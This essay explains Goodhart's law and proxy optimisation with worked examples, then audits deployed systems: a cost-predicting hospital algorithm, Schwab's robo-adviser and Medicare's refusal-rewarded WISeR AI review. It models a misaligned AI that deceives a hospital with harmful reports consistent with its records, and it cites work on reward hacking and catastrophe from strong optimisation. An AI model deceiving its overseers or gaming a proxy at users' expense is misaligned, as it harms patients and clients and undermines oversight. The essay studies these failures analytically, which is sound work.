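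*Adversarial* failure requires another person with their own goals. If a lender's software looks at applicants' credit-card balances on the last day of the month, applicants can pay off their cards on the 30th and borrow again on the 1st. The balance then predicts default less well because applicants know the lender uses it. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

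Regressional failure is the mildest of the four kinds of failure and the only one that is unavoidable with an inexact metric. Goodhart's law alone is therefore a reason to expect that optimising a proxy will benefit users less than the metric suggests, but not necessarily that it will harm them.

### A worked example

Suppose a diabetes clinic has 100 hours of nurses' time a week. Scheduling software divides it into x hours of eye screening, which the clinic counts, and y hours of talking to patients about diet and medicines, which it doesn't count. Let the patients' welfare be

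W = √x + √y, with x + y = 100

The square roots mean that the first few hours of each activity do the most good. The software's objective is to maximise x alone.

| Screening (x) | Conversation (y) | Welfare (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Early gains in welfare are no evidence that more optimisation is safe. Raising screening from 20 hours to 50 lifts welfare from 13.4 to 14.1. A manager who could measure patients' welfare at this point would see the improvement and might well ask for more screening, but every further hour does harm. Welfare is back to 13.4 at 80 hours and falls to 10 at 100. The hundredth hour alone lowers it by 0.95, more than the first 30 added hours raised it.

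This is because an extra hour of screening adds about 1/(2√x) to welfare, while losing the hour of conversation it replaces subtracts about 1/(2√y). When x is 20 and y is 80, these are 0.11 and 0.06, so the swap raises welfare. When x is 80 and y is 20, the values are reversed and the swap lowers welfare. As conversation approaches zero, the welfare lost with each further hour grows without limit, but each swap still adds only one to the screening count.

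Whether optimising a proxy raises the true reward before lowering it can depend on which outputs the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model with five possible outputs, whose average true reward starts at 0.31. If the proxy overrates some rare, poor outputs, optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. If the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

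### When welfare must eventually fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that:

- a person values several attributes of the world, and her welfare rises continuously with each of them;
- a shared resource limit prevents her from having more of everything;
- each attribute has a minimum value;
- the system's proxy rises with some of these attributes but omits at least one;
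- the system changes the world bit by bit until the proxy reaches its maximum, or gets as close as one likes.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

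A portfolio program that maximised only expected return would put all of a client's savings into the single asset with the highest expected return, however risky. Wealthfront's formula avoids this because it also caps variance, a measure of risk.

The first theorem doesn't establish that anyone is worse off, since the omitted attributes might hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that, for every level of welfare, the set of states that respect the resource limit and provide at least that much welfare is *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the limit or drops welfare below the chosen level. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any given level. If it doesn't hold, the system could maximise at least one incomplete proxy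 without this result.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra welfare from allocating one more unit of the resource to it. As the system puts more of the resource into the attributes it counts, their sensitivity falls, and exchanges that once benefited the person start to leave her worse off.

Their own example is a content recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible welfare is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever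 two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that compactness doesn't pick out the right cases. It is too weak because welfare need not fall if the omitted attributes can't go very low. In Neth's example, someone values happiness and beauty equally and starts with 2 units of each. A system that maximises only happiness leaves her with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than where she began. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any welfare function with a floor. A proxy can surely fail a patient even if there is a limit to how bad her life can get. This happens in the clinic example, where welfare has a floor because square roots never go below zero.

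Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in the best achievable states, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then does not reach the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

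The clinic meets both conditions if it starts with 20 hours of screening. The best schedule divides the time equally, and no schedule without conversation gives patients more than 10, compared with 13.4 at the start. If the clinic had started with no screening, its patients would have started at 10, and maximising screening would have left them no worse off. Neth's conditions are also easier to check than compactness, because Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes. A nurse could probably say whether patients would be worse off than now if nobody ever talked to them, even if the nurse couldn't put a number on an hour's conversation.

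Neth also defines two measures of the damage. By the end, the clinic's patients are 14.1 − 10 = 4.1 worse off than under the best schedule, and 3.4 worse off than at the start. A clinic could use the larger figure to decide how much is worth spending on measuring welfare properly. Neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say how soon the losses arrive, because that depends on the route the system takes.

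### Limiting impact and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to forbid the system to change any attribute outside the proxy. Any gain in a suitably designed proxy is then a gain in welfare, because nothing else has changed. But the clinic already uses all 100 hours, so fixing conversation at 80 hours also fixes screening at 20 and leaves nothing for the software to change. The rule helps only when some resources are unused, such as nurses' idle time. It also requires the developer to know which attributes the system must leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this list may be long and partly unknown.

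Their other remedy is to update the objective interactively. At regular intervals a person inspects the state of the world and gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. This fails in the worst case, because the system might sacrifice a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone looks. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as raising the proxy requires. Welfare then rises if the person builds the proxy from the most sensitive attributes and the system moves slowly enough between inspections. The clinic would reward screening only until it reached 50 hours. They also prove that combining the remedies reaches the best possible outcome. At each step, the system trades only the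 most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leaves the others unchanged.

Neth objects that this requires someone to know how sensitive welfare is to every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't measure such things. A less demanding policy is to optimise until welfare starts to fall and then stop. The clinic would need to know only whether patients were getting better or worse, but even this can be hard to tell. Retinopathy takes years to destroy sight, and patients may get worse for reasons unrelated to the software, such as a bad flu season.

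Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the single proxy with a large collection of requirements, each with its own pass mark. Exceeding a pass mark brings no extra credit, so extra screening can't make up for neglected conversation. They test the system on requirements held back from training, much as developers test a model on fresh examples. Their simpler test estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much worse a system does on the whole population of requirements than on the ones used in training. By their formula, an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 3,506 newly drawn requirements. A clinic seems unlikely to write that many, and they would also have to represent what the clinic really wants.

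### Strong incentives and unmeasured work

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment contracts long before. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The worker cares only about total effort and is happy to do some work for a fixed wage, divided however the employer asks. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, an hour on that task pays more than an hour on the other, so the worker abandons the unmeasured task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

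A less extreme version allows the two tasks to compete only partly. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of measured and unmeasured effort are worth to the employer, and k is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour of drill is worth 3 and an hour of discussion is worth 4. If an extra hour of drill displaces half an hour of discussion, the bonus should be 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces three quarters of an hour, there should be no bonus. But if drill makes discussion easier, so that an extra hour of it leads to an extra half-hour of discussion, the bonus should rise to 5. Strong incentives are dangerous only when the tasks compete.

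*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems. Software doesn't get tired, so "effort" has to stand for something else that is scarce, such as the patient's attention or the length of a consultation. The result applies more directly to the people around the system, such as the staff of a clinic that earns a fee for every AI scan.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, which is an argument for narrow tools. A clinic could let software read retinal photographs, hold it to a strict standard of accuracy, and pay nurses a fixed wage to talk to patients. The separation keeps the accuracy standard from drawing the nurses' attention away from patients, though the two activities would still compete for the clinic's budget.

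### How much to tell an AI system that might be misaligned

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much patient information a hospital should give an AI system when it doesn't know whether the system is pursuing the right objective. In their model, the hospital knows from past records what share of patients need a risky treatment. It gives the AI an additional fact about each patient, such as the time pattern of an irregular heartbeat, and the AI reports how this fact relates to the need for treatment. The hospital then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need the treatment. It scores 1 for each correct treatment, −1 for each needless one and 0 for each patient it doesn't treat, so a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one gives the most harmful report that is consistent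 with the hospital's records.

Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment. Without the AI, the hospital's best choice is to treat nobody, which scores 0. The hospital then gives the AI a fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the average score is 0.4. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the records. The hospital treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

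It can limit the damage by revealing something that picks out a smaller group of just under 20% of patients. To get the remaining patients treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them needed treatment, but that would be more than 40% of all patients, which contradicts the records. The AI can therefore influence treatment only in the small group, and the average score lies between about −0.2 and 0.2.

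Let a be the chance that the AI is misaligned. If the hospital weighs the best and worst cases by their chances, providing full information gives an expected score of 0.4 − a, providing information about only the small group gives 0.2 − 0.4a, and providing none gives 0. The hospital should therefore provide full information if a is below one third, information about the small group if a is between one third and one half, and nothing if a is above one half. If fewer than one third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, limiting the information to the small group has no advantage, and the hospital should either trust the AI fully or not use it.

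These figures are for an AI that knows the truth and does as much harm as it can without being detected. A tool with a poor proxy will usually make less damaging mistakes, and a hospital that treated every imperfect tool as if it were trying to do harm would give up a lot of benefit. The model also leaves out the most obvious safeguard, following up with patients to see who needed the treatment.

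### When a proxy is harmless

Neth gives a case in which maximising a proxy also maximises welfare. Someone has 5 units to divide between x and y, her welfare is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y always adds twice as much welfare as a unit of x, so the system should put all 5 units into y. A proxy is also safe when raising it doesn't reduce the attributes it omits. For example, software can get better at reading retinal photographs without taking more of a nurse's time.

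Some errors in a reward hardly affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that training generally doesn't make an output more likely if its reward is below the system's current average. Suppose a medical chatbot's answers score 5 out of 10 on average. An error that gives a terrible answer 2 instead of 1 matters little, but one that gives a dangerous answer 9 matters a great deal.

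The size of rare errors matters too. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the goal changes as the minimum proxy score is raised. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1, each extra point required on the proxy eventually raises the goal by about 0.8 of a point. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero.

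The result changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, while huge values of the goal remain rare. A very high score is then probably due to a large error. For example, an investment fund that reports a return of 300% is more likely to have made a mistake or committed fraud than to have earned that return through skill. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal. With one choice of tail, once the required score is high enough, doubling it cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter.

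Optimising a proxy can harm users even if the proxy correlated strongly with their welfare in past data. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 1, 2 or 3 units at a low, medium or high dose, and the patient's welfare is 1, 2 or 0 respectively, because the high dose makes people faint. Doctors have given 60% of past patients the low dose, 39% the medium dose and 1% the high dose. In their records, the fall in blood pressure has a correlation of 0.83 with welfare, which most researchers would consider excellent. Software that maximises the fall in blood pressure will still give everyone the high dose, the worst of the three. If no doctor had ever prescribed the high dose, the correlation would have been 1.

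*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) explains that a correlation describes outcomes under the choices people made in the past, while the results of optimisation depend on the consequences of choices the system might make instead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example for language models, in which a reward looks predictive during training but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers. A developer therefore has to validate a proxy on the kinds of decision the optimised system will make.

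### Which assumptions hold in practice

Few real systems optimise a fixed proxy to its maximum. The makers of IDx-DR locked its threshold before the trial, so it didn't drift towards more referrals during the trial. Companies also revise their metrics, as Facebook did. The FDA's rules on new filings make frequent updates harder for a medical device than for a news feed.

Training also stops short of the optimum, for three reasons given in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025): a model can't represent every possible function, it learns from limited data, and the training procedure finds only an approximate solution. These shortfalls may keep a system away from the harmful extreme, but they don't steer it towards the user's welfare. Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. In the clinic example, the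 screening figures rise just as smoothly after 50 hours as before, so they don't reveal that point. Maier and colleagues further claim that severe failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. This is less well supported, because a developer who doesn't know whether the errors have a heavy tail has no reason to assume that they do.

The shared resource limit is realistic only for some decisions. Referring more people uses up specialists' appointments, but reading a photograph more accurately takes nothing from other patients, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies better to a tool's referral rule than to its image analysis. All these models also represent the user's welfare with a single, settled function, which people with inconsistent preferences don't have.

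The possible damage depends on how many options the system has. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that choose among a vast range of strategies and are rewarded only for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe and a suitably limited system is useful. IDx-DR has only two instructions to choose from, so the worst it could do is give every patient the wrong one, which would be serious but limited. An agent with access to a client's bank accounts, mortgage and tax returns would have many more ways to improve its score that harm the client.

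## Audits and official records of deployed systems in health care and finance

Companies rarely publish the documents and data that show what their products optimise, but researchers, regulators and campaigners have obtained them for a hospital algorithm, an automated investment adviser and a Medicare pilot. Such records are good evidence of a system's objective, because somebody had to write it down in code, a business analysis or a contract, but weaker evidence of harm, which depends on how the same patients or investors would have fared under a different objective.

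### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial software to decide who needs help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used program, which is typical of software that affects millions of patients.

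The program's makers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year. Its inputs included age, diagnoses, medicines and past bills, but not race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra help automatically.

The auditors examined scores from a large teaching hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They used the patients' bills and medical records to compare the scores with spending and illness. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the program was fair as a forecast of spending. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

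This happened because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was about $1,800 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and the auditors attributed it to unequal access to care. Even a model that predicted spending perfectly would therefore have underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

The auditors simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

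The auditors also trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second figure is still well below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used race to decide which patients to exchange, and the models weren't given patients' race.

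The program's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The auditors suggested replacing the cost label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, while keeping the same inputs and training method. With this index, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

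This is unusually clear evidence that the label caused most of the problem, since nothing else had changed. It is less clear how much the old label hurt patients, because the auditors counted illnesses and didn't measure how much the extra help improved patients' health or what happened to those who missed out. Some very sick patients may gain much less from a dedicated nurse than some who are less sick.

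Total cost is a poor thing to predict even if a hospital runs the programme to prevent expensive emergencies, because it includes planned operations and other bills that no nurse could prevent. The auditors tried a label that counted only avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and it also selected more Black patients than total cost did.

### Choosing labels and inputs

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a subtler mismatch than the one between cost and illness. Target specification bias arises when a label differs from the outcome that decision makers have in mind, and it can occur even if every label is correct.

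Doctors often want to know how different patients would fare under the same care, but medical records contain only the outcomes under the care each patient received. This is why the model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, even though hospitals had counted the deaths correctly.

Diagnostic tools can have the same problem. If developers train software to recognise skin cancer from biopsy results, the data may contain few early cancers in Black patients, because American doctors typically diagnose them at a later stage. This can happen even if the laboratory reads every sample correctly. As Tal explains, a doctor wants to predict the diagnosis a patient would receive if testing were equally timely and reliable for everyone. He argues that developers should report accuracy relative to this outcome instead of counting how often a model matches its labels. This is difficult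 because nobody observes the outcome directly, and estimating it requires assumptions about why some patients get better care.

Tal's argument also applies to the improved label in the hospital audit. A chronic condition appears in a patient's records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients have worse access to doctors, they probably have more undiagnosed illness, which the new label would miss. The 84% reduction in bias is therefore relative to recorded illness, and the remaining bias relative to actual illness could be larger than the other 16%.

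Developers who can't get a better label can still choose the model's inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that the usual advice to include every available input can fail when the label is a proxy. The advice is based on a model's ability to ignore information that doesn't help.

Two hypothetical patients each have three illnesses on record. One lives near a hospital, where doctors record three quarters of their patients' illnesses, so she actually has four. The other lives far away, where doctors record only half, so he has six. The hospital spends $3,000 per illness on her and $1,500 per illness on him, or $12,000 and $9,000 in total. A model that predicts spending from only the number of recorded illnesses gives them the same score. If developers add distance from the hospital, the model predicts spending better,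 but it ranks the healthier patient as needier.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z an input the developer might add. Suppose the model's prediction is linear in Z. If, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome (or the reverse), leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting Y. In the example, X is the number of recorded illnesses and Z is living near the hospital.

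Zanger-Tishler and colleagues take their main example from criminal justice. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data contain only arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. In synthetic data, adding the defendant's neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest, but it made predictions of crime worse when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

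If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, adding more inputs generally helps, as is usually advised. A developer can check from data how an input relates to the proxy, but usually has to judge how it relates to the true outcome, which requires understanding how the records were produced. Leaving out an input also doesn't remove the need for a better label. The hospital program left out race and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

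### Schwab's automated adviser

Charles Schwab, an American brokerage, launched the automated investment service Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee. The service held between 6% and 29.4% of each client's money in cash, depending on the portfolio. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab made money from this cash by moving it to an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

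From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios and that the service sought optimal returns. According to the SEC, the firm's own analyses had found that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less for the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, said the real basis for the allocation was "how much money the company wanted to make".

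One can write such a policy as an extra constraint on the kind of formula that Wealthfront publishes:

maximise μ(p), subject to σ²(p) ≤ v and cash(p) ≥ c

The software still maximises expected return under a ceiling on risk, but it must now also hold at least a share c of the money in cash. This constraint cannot raise the highest achievable return, because it only rules out portfolios. If the best portfolio already holds enough cash, the constraint does not reduce the client's expected return. Otherwise, it does. Someone who inspected only the quantity being maximised would miss this conflict between the cash requirement and the client's return.

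The cost of holding cash can resemble an ordinary fee, although the client is never billed for it. Suppose cash pays 0.5% a year and a low-risk bond fund returns 2.5%. A client with $100,000 gives up $120 a year if the adviser keeps 6% of her money in cash instead of in the fund, and $588 if it keeps 29.4%. The larger loss is equivalent to an annual fee of 0.59%, more than twice Wealthfront's 0.25%.

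Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. About $52 million was profits and interest they had to give up, and $135 million was a penalty. The money went to harmed clients, but neither sum is an estimate of their losses. A client's loss depends on which assets she would otherwise have held and how markets moved. In a year when both shares and bonds fell, a large cash holding could have left her better off.

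The SEC charged the firm with misleading disclosures, not with breaking a rule about how much cash a portfolio may hold. American advisers may keep a conflict of interest if they fully disclose it. The settlement therefore made it riskier for a firm to hide a revenue goal, but it did not resolve whether software should pursue one.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two to propose a rule on software that predicts or influences investors' behaviour. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to check whether such software took the firm's interests into account. If the software put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosure alone would not have been enough. The firm could have done this, for example, by removing its revenue from the software's calculation or by adding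 a counterweight so that revenue no longer changed the advice.

Supporters argued that disclosure works badly for this kind of technology. A model can learn which prompts lead each client to trade and use them on millions of people at once. Few clients would understand a description of the model, and the description might be out of date within weeks. On this view, the Schwab case was easy because staff had written the conflict down, whereas a model trained to raise revenue could find ways of doing so that nobody at the firm had planned.

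Opponents objected mainly to the rule's breadth. It covered almost any algorithm or model that guides investment decisions, which could include a spreadsheet used to recommend a mix of shares and bonds. It also treated any use of such technology that took the firm's interest into account as a conflict, although businesses consider their own interest in almost everything they do. Critics expected firms to abandon useful tools to avoid the cost of testing and documenting them. Many also thought the rule unnecessary, since advisers and brokers already had duties to their clients and the SEC had punished Schwab without it.

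That last argument is weaker than it looks. The SEC settled with Schwab in 2022 over conduct that began in 2015, and existing law let it act because the firm had misled its clients. It would be harder for the SEC to act against a firm that buried an accurate disclosure in a long document. But the objection that the rule was too broad was a good one, and the SEC could have met much of it by limiting the rule to software whose objective or constraints include the firm's revenue.

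The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with several other unfinished rules. It said it did not intend to issue final versions and that any future action would require a new proposal. American advisers therefore remain subject to the older duties of loyalty, care and disclosure.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional form pays doctors and hospitals for each service and seldom requires advance approval. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, private technology companies now use AI to review requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical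 nerve stimulators. Doctors may treat a patient without asking first, but a company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

CMS has a reasonable case for trying this pilot. A doctor who earns a fee for every injection has an incentive to give too many, and unnecessary procedures waste money and expose patients to pain and complications. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS cited an estimate that about 25% of American health spending is waste. Private insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the alternative to traditional Medicare, already use similar technology. According to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), some of these insurers said approval was almost instantaneous for services with very clear criteria. The pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, so in principle every patient who qualified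 for a treatment before still does.

The controversy is mainly about how CMS pays the companies. For each refused request that qualifies, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The *benchmark* is what Medicare typically spends in the area when a patient has the service, including most other items billed for the same day but not the patient's own share of the cost. The *discount* is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors refused in 2025 as medically unnecessary. It keeps the company from being paid for savings that would have happened anyway. The *quality multiplier* is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn between 60% and 84%, and 90% for those below 60%.

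If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal, it earns $450 with a top quality score and $405 with the worst possible score.

Medicare normally reimburses the companies that process its claims for the cost of reviewing them, whatever they decide. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, identifies the new pay structure as one reason the pilot could change which claims Medicare pays. The decision also notes that Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the money they recover. But those auditors review bills after Medicare has paid them, so their decisions come too late to prevent treatment.

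WISeR aims to prevent care that patients don't need, and its proxy for this is the number and value of refusals that last. The proxy matches that aim when a doctor accepts a refusal because the treatment was unnecessary. But the company earns the same $450 if the treatment was needed and the doctor gave up on the paperwork or the patient got tired of waiting.

### Safeguards against wrongful refusals

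CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out several protections. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. The company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service and must cover the cost of all repeat reviews. It receives nothing for a refusal that is later reversed, and it must return the money if an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid.

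These rules remove some of the incentive to refuse good requests. Let P be the payment for a lasting refusal, r the chance that someone reverses the refusal, and k the extra cost of handling resubmissions and calls. Refusing is more profitable than approving when

(1 − r) × P > k

With P at $450 and k at $60, this is true whenever r is below about 87%. The company would save money by refusing a request with a 50% chance of reversal, even if the patient clearly needed the treatment, but would lose money by refusing one that the doctor was almost certain to pursue successfully. A company that followed the formula alone would refuse requests from the doctors least likely to persist, who may work in small practices with nobody to handle the paperwork.

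Losing payment after an appeal is a limited deterrent, because when a company refuses a request for permission, a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment anyway, billed Medicare and had the bill rejected. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no bill and so nothing to appeal. Resubmitting the request is more practical, but it also depends on someone at the clinic having the time.

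The quality scores cover the accuracy and timeliness of decisions. They affect pay only slightly, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, emphasises. A company that fell from the top quality band to the bottom would lose 10% of its pay, which it could make up by increasing its lasting refusals by a little over 11% (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). But CMS can also audit companies' decisions, withhold payments or expel a company from the pilot, and these threats may matter more than the pay adjustment.

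Review by a clinician is the most important safeguard if clinicians exercise independent judgement. EFF cites research in which AI recommendations influenced the people who were supposed to check them. The clinicians also work for companies that earn more from refusals, though a reviewer's own pay does not necessarily depend on the outcome.

CMS has added an exemption, known as gold-carding, for reliable providers. CMS says a provider qualifies by submitting at least 10 requests in an assessment period and having at least 90% approved. National Law Review reported that the exemptions would start in Washington state on 6 July 2026, with other states to follow. Exemption saves providers a lot of work, but the companies that review requests can't earn anything by refusing an exempt provider's requests. Because these companies also decide which requests to approve, they have an incentive to keep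 providers below 90%. CMS partly addresses this by forbidding them to set a stricter threshold.

### Delays and refusals in the first months

EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot in March 2026. It released about 1,000 pages in September. In October it released more than 800 more, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. These included letters in which CMS had challenged four of the six companies between January and March.

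Hanson summarises the letters, and most of the complaints in them concern basic administration. Genzeon, which covers New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although its agreement required an initial decision within three days. Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients in Arizona. In Ohio, Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. CMS also told Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, that doctors had received blank or incomplete letters and that the company's pattern of refusals raised questions.

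Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined the pilot about a month after the others, replied that its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

The short preparation time explains the delays better than the pay formula does. A company earns nothing by answering late, and lateness can lower its quality score. According to the records, CMS launched the pilot only six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The formula encourages the opposite, since companies earn nothing for approvals.

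The refusals are more consistent with the incentive. According to EFF, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after human review, compared with 92% nationally in Medicare Advantage. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) takes these figures from EFF's legal complaint, which cites an analysis by the *Washington Post*.

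If both Texas figures describe the same requests, people eventually approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first. This suggests that the first decisions were often wrong or that the requests lacked documents. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is less informative because CMS chose the 13 services on suspicion of waste, so one would expect more refusals than for medical care in general. Companies can also refuse requests because of technical errors, and those refusals are not evidence of whether the patient needed treatment.

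A more informative test would compare how often companies refuse expensive and cheap services when the medical case is equally strong. The formula rewards companies for refusing expensive services more often, whereas confusion over paperwork should affect both about equally. Researchers would need the individual decisions, which CMS has not released.

Doctors and patients have described harm directly. In a survey about Innovaccer that EFF obtained, one respondent reported patients "crying in pain" while they waited for procedures. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets an injection for back pain every three months. He spent 10 hours on the road over two trips, because he learned on the first that he needed approval and had to return for the injection. According to a report by Senator Maria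 Cantwell that Hanson describes, an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

These accounts are good evidence that the pilot delayed care and that some people suffered as a result. They can't show how common this was, since people with complaints are more likely to answer a survey about a company. Patients who avoided an unnecessary operation would count in the pilot's favour, but the records don't identify them, and they might not know they had benefited.

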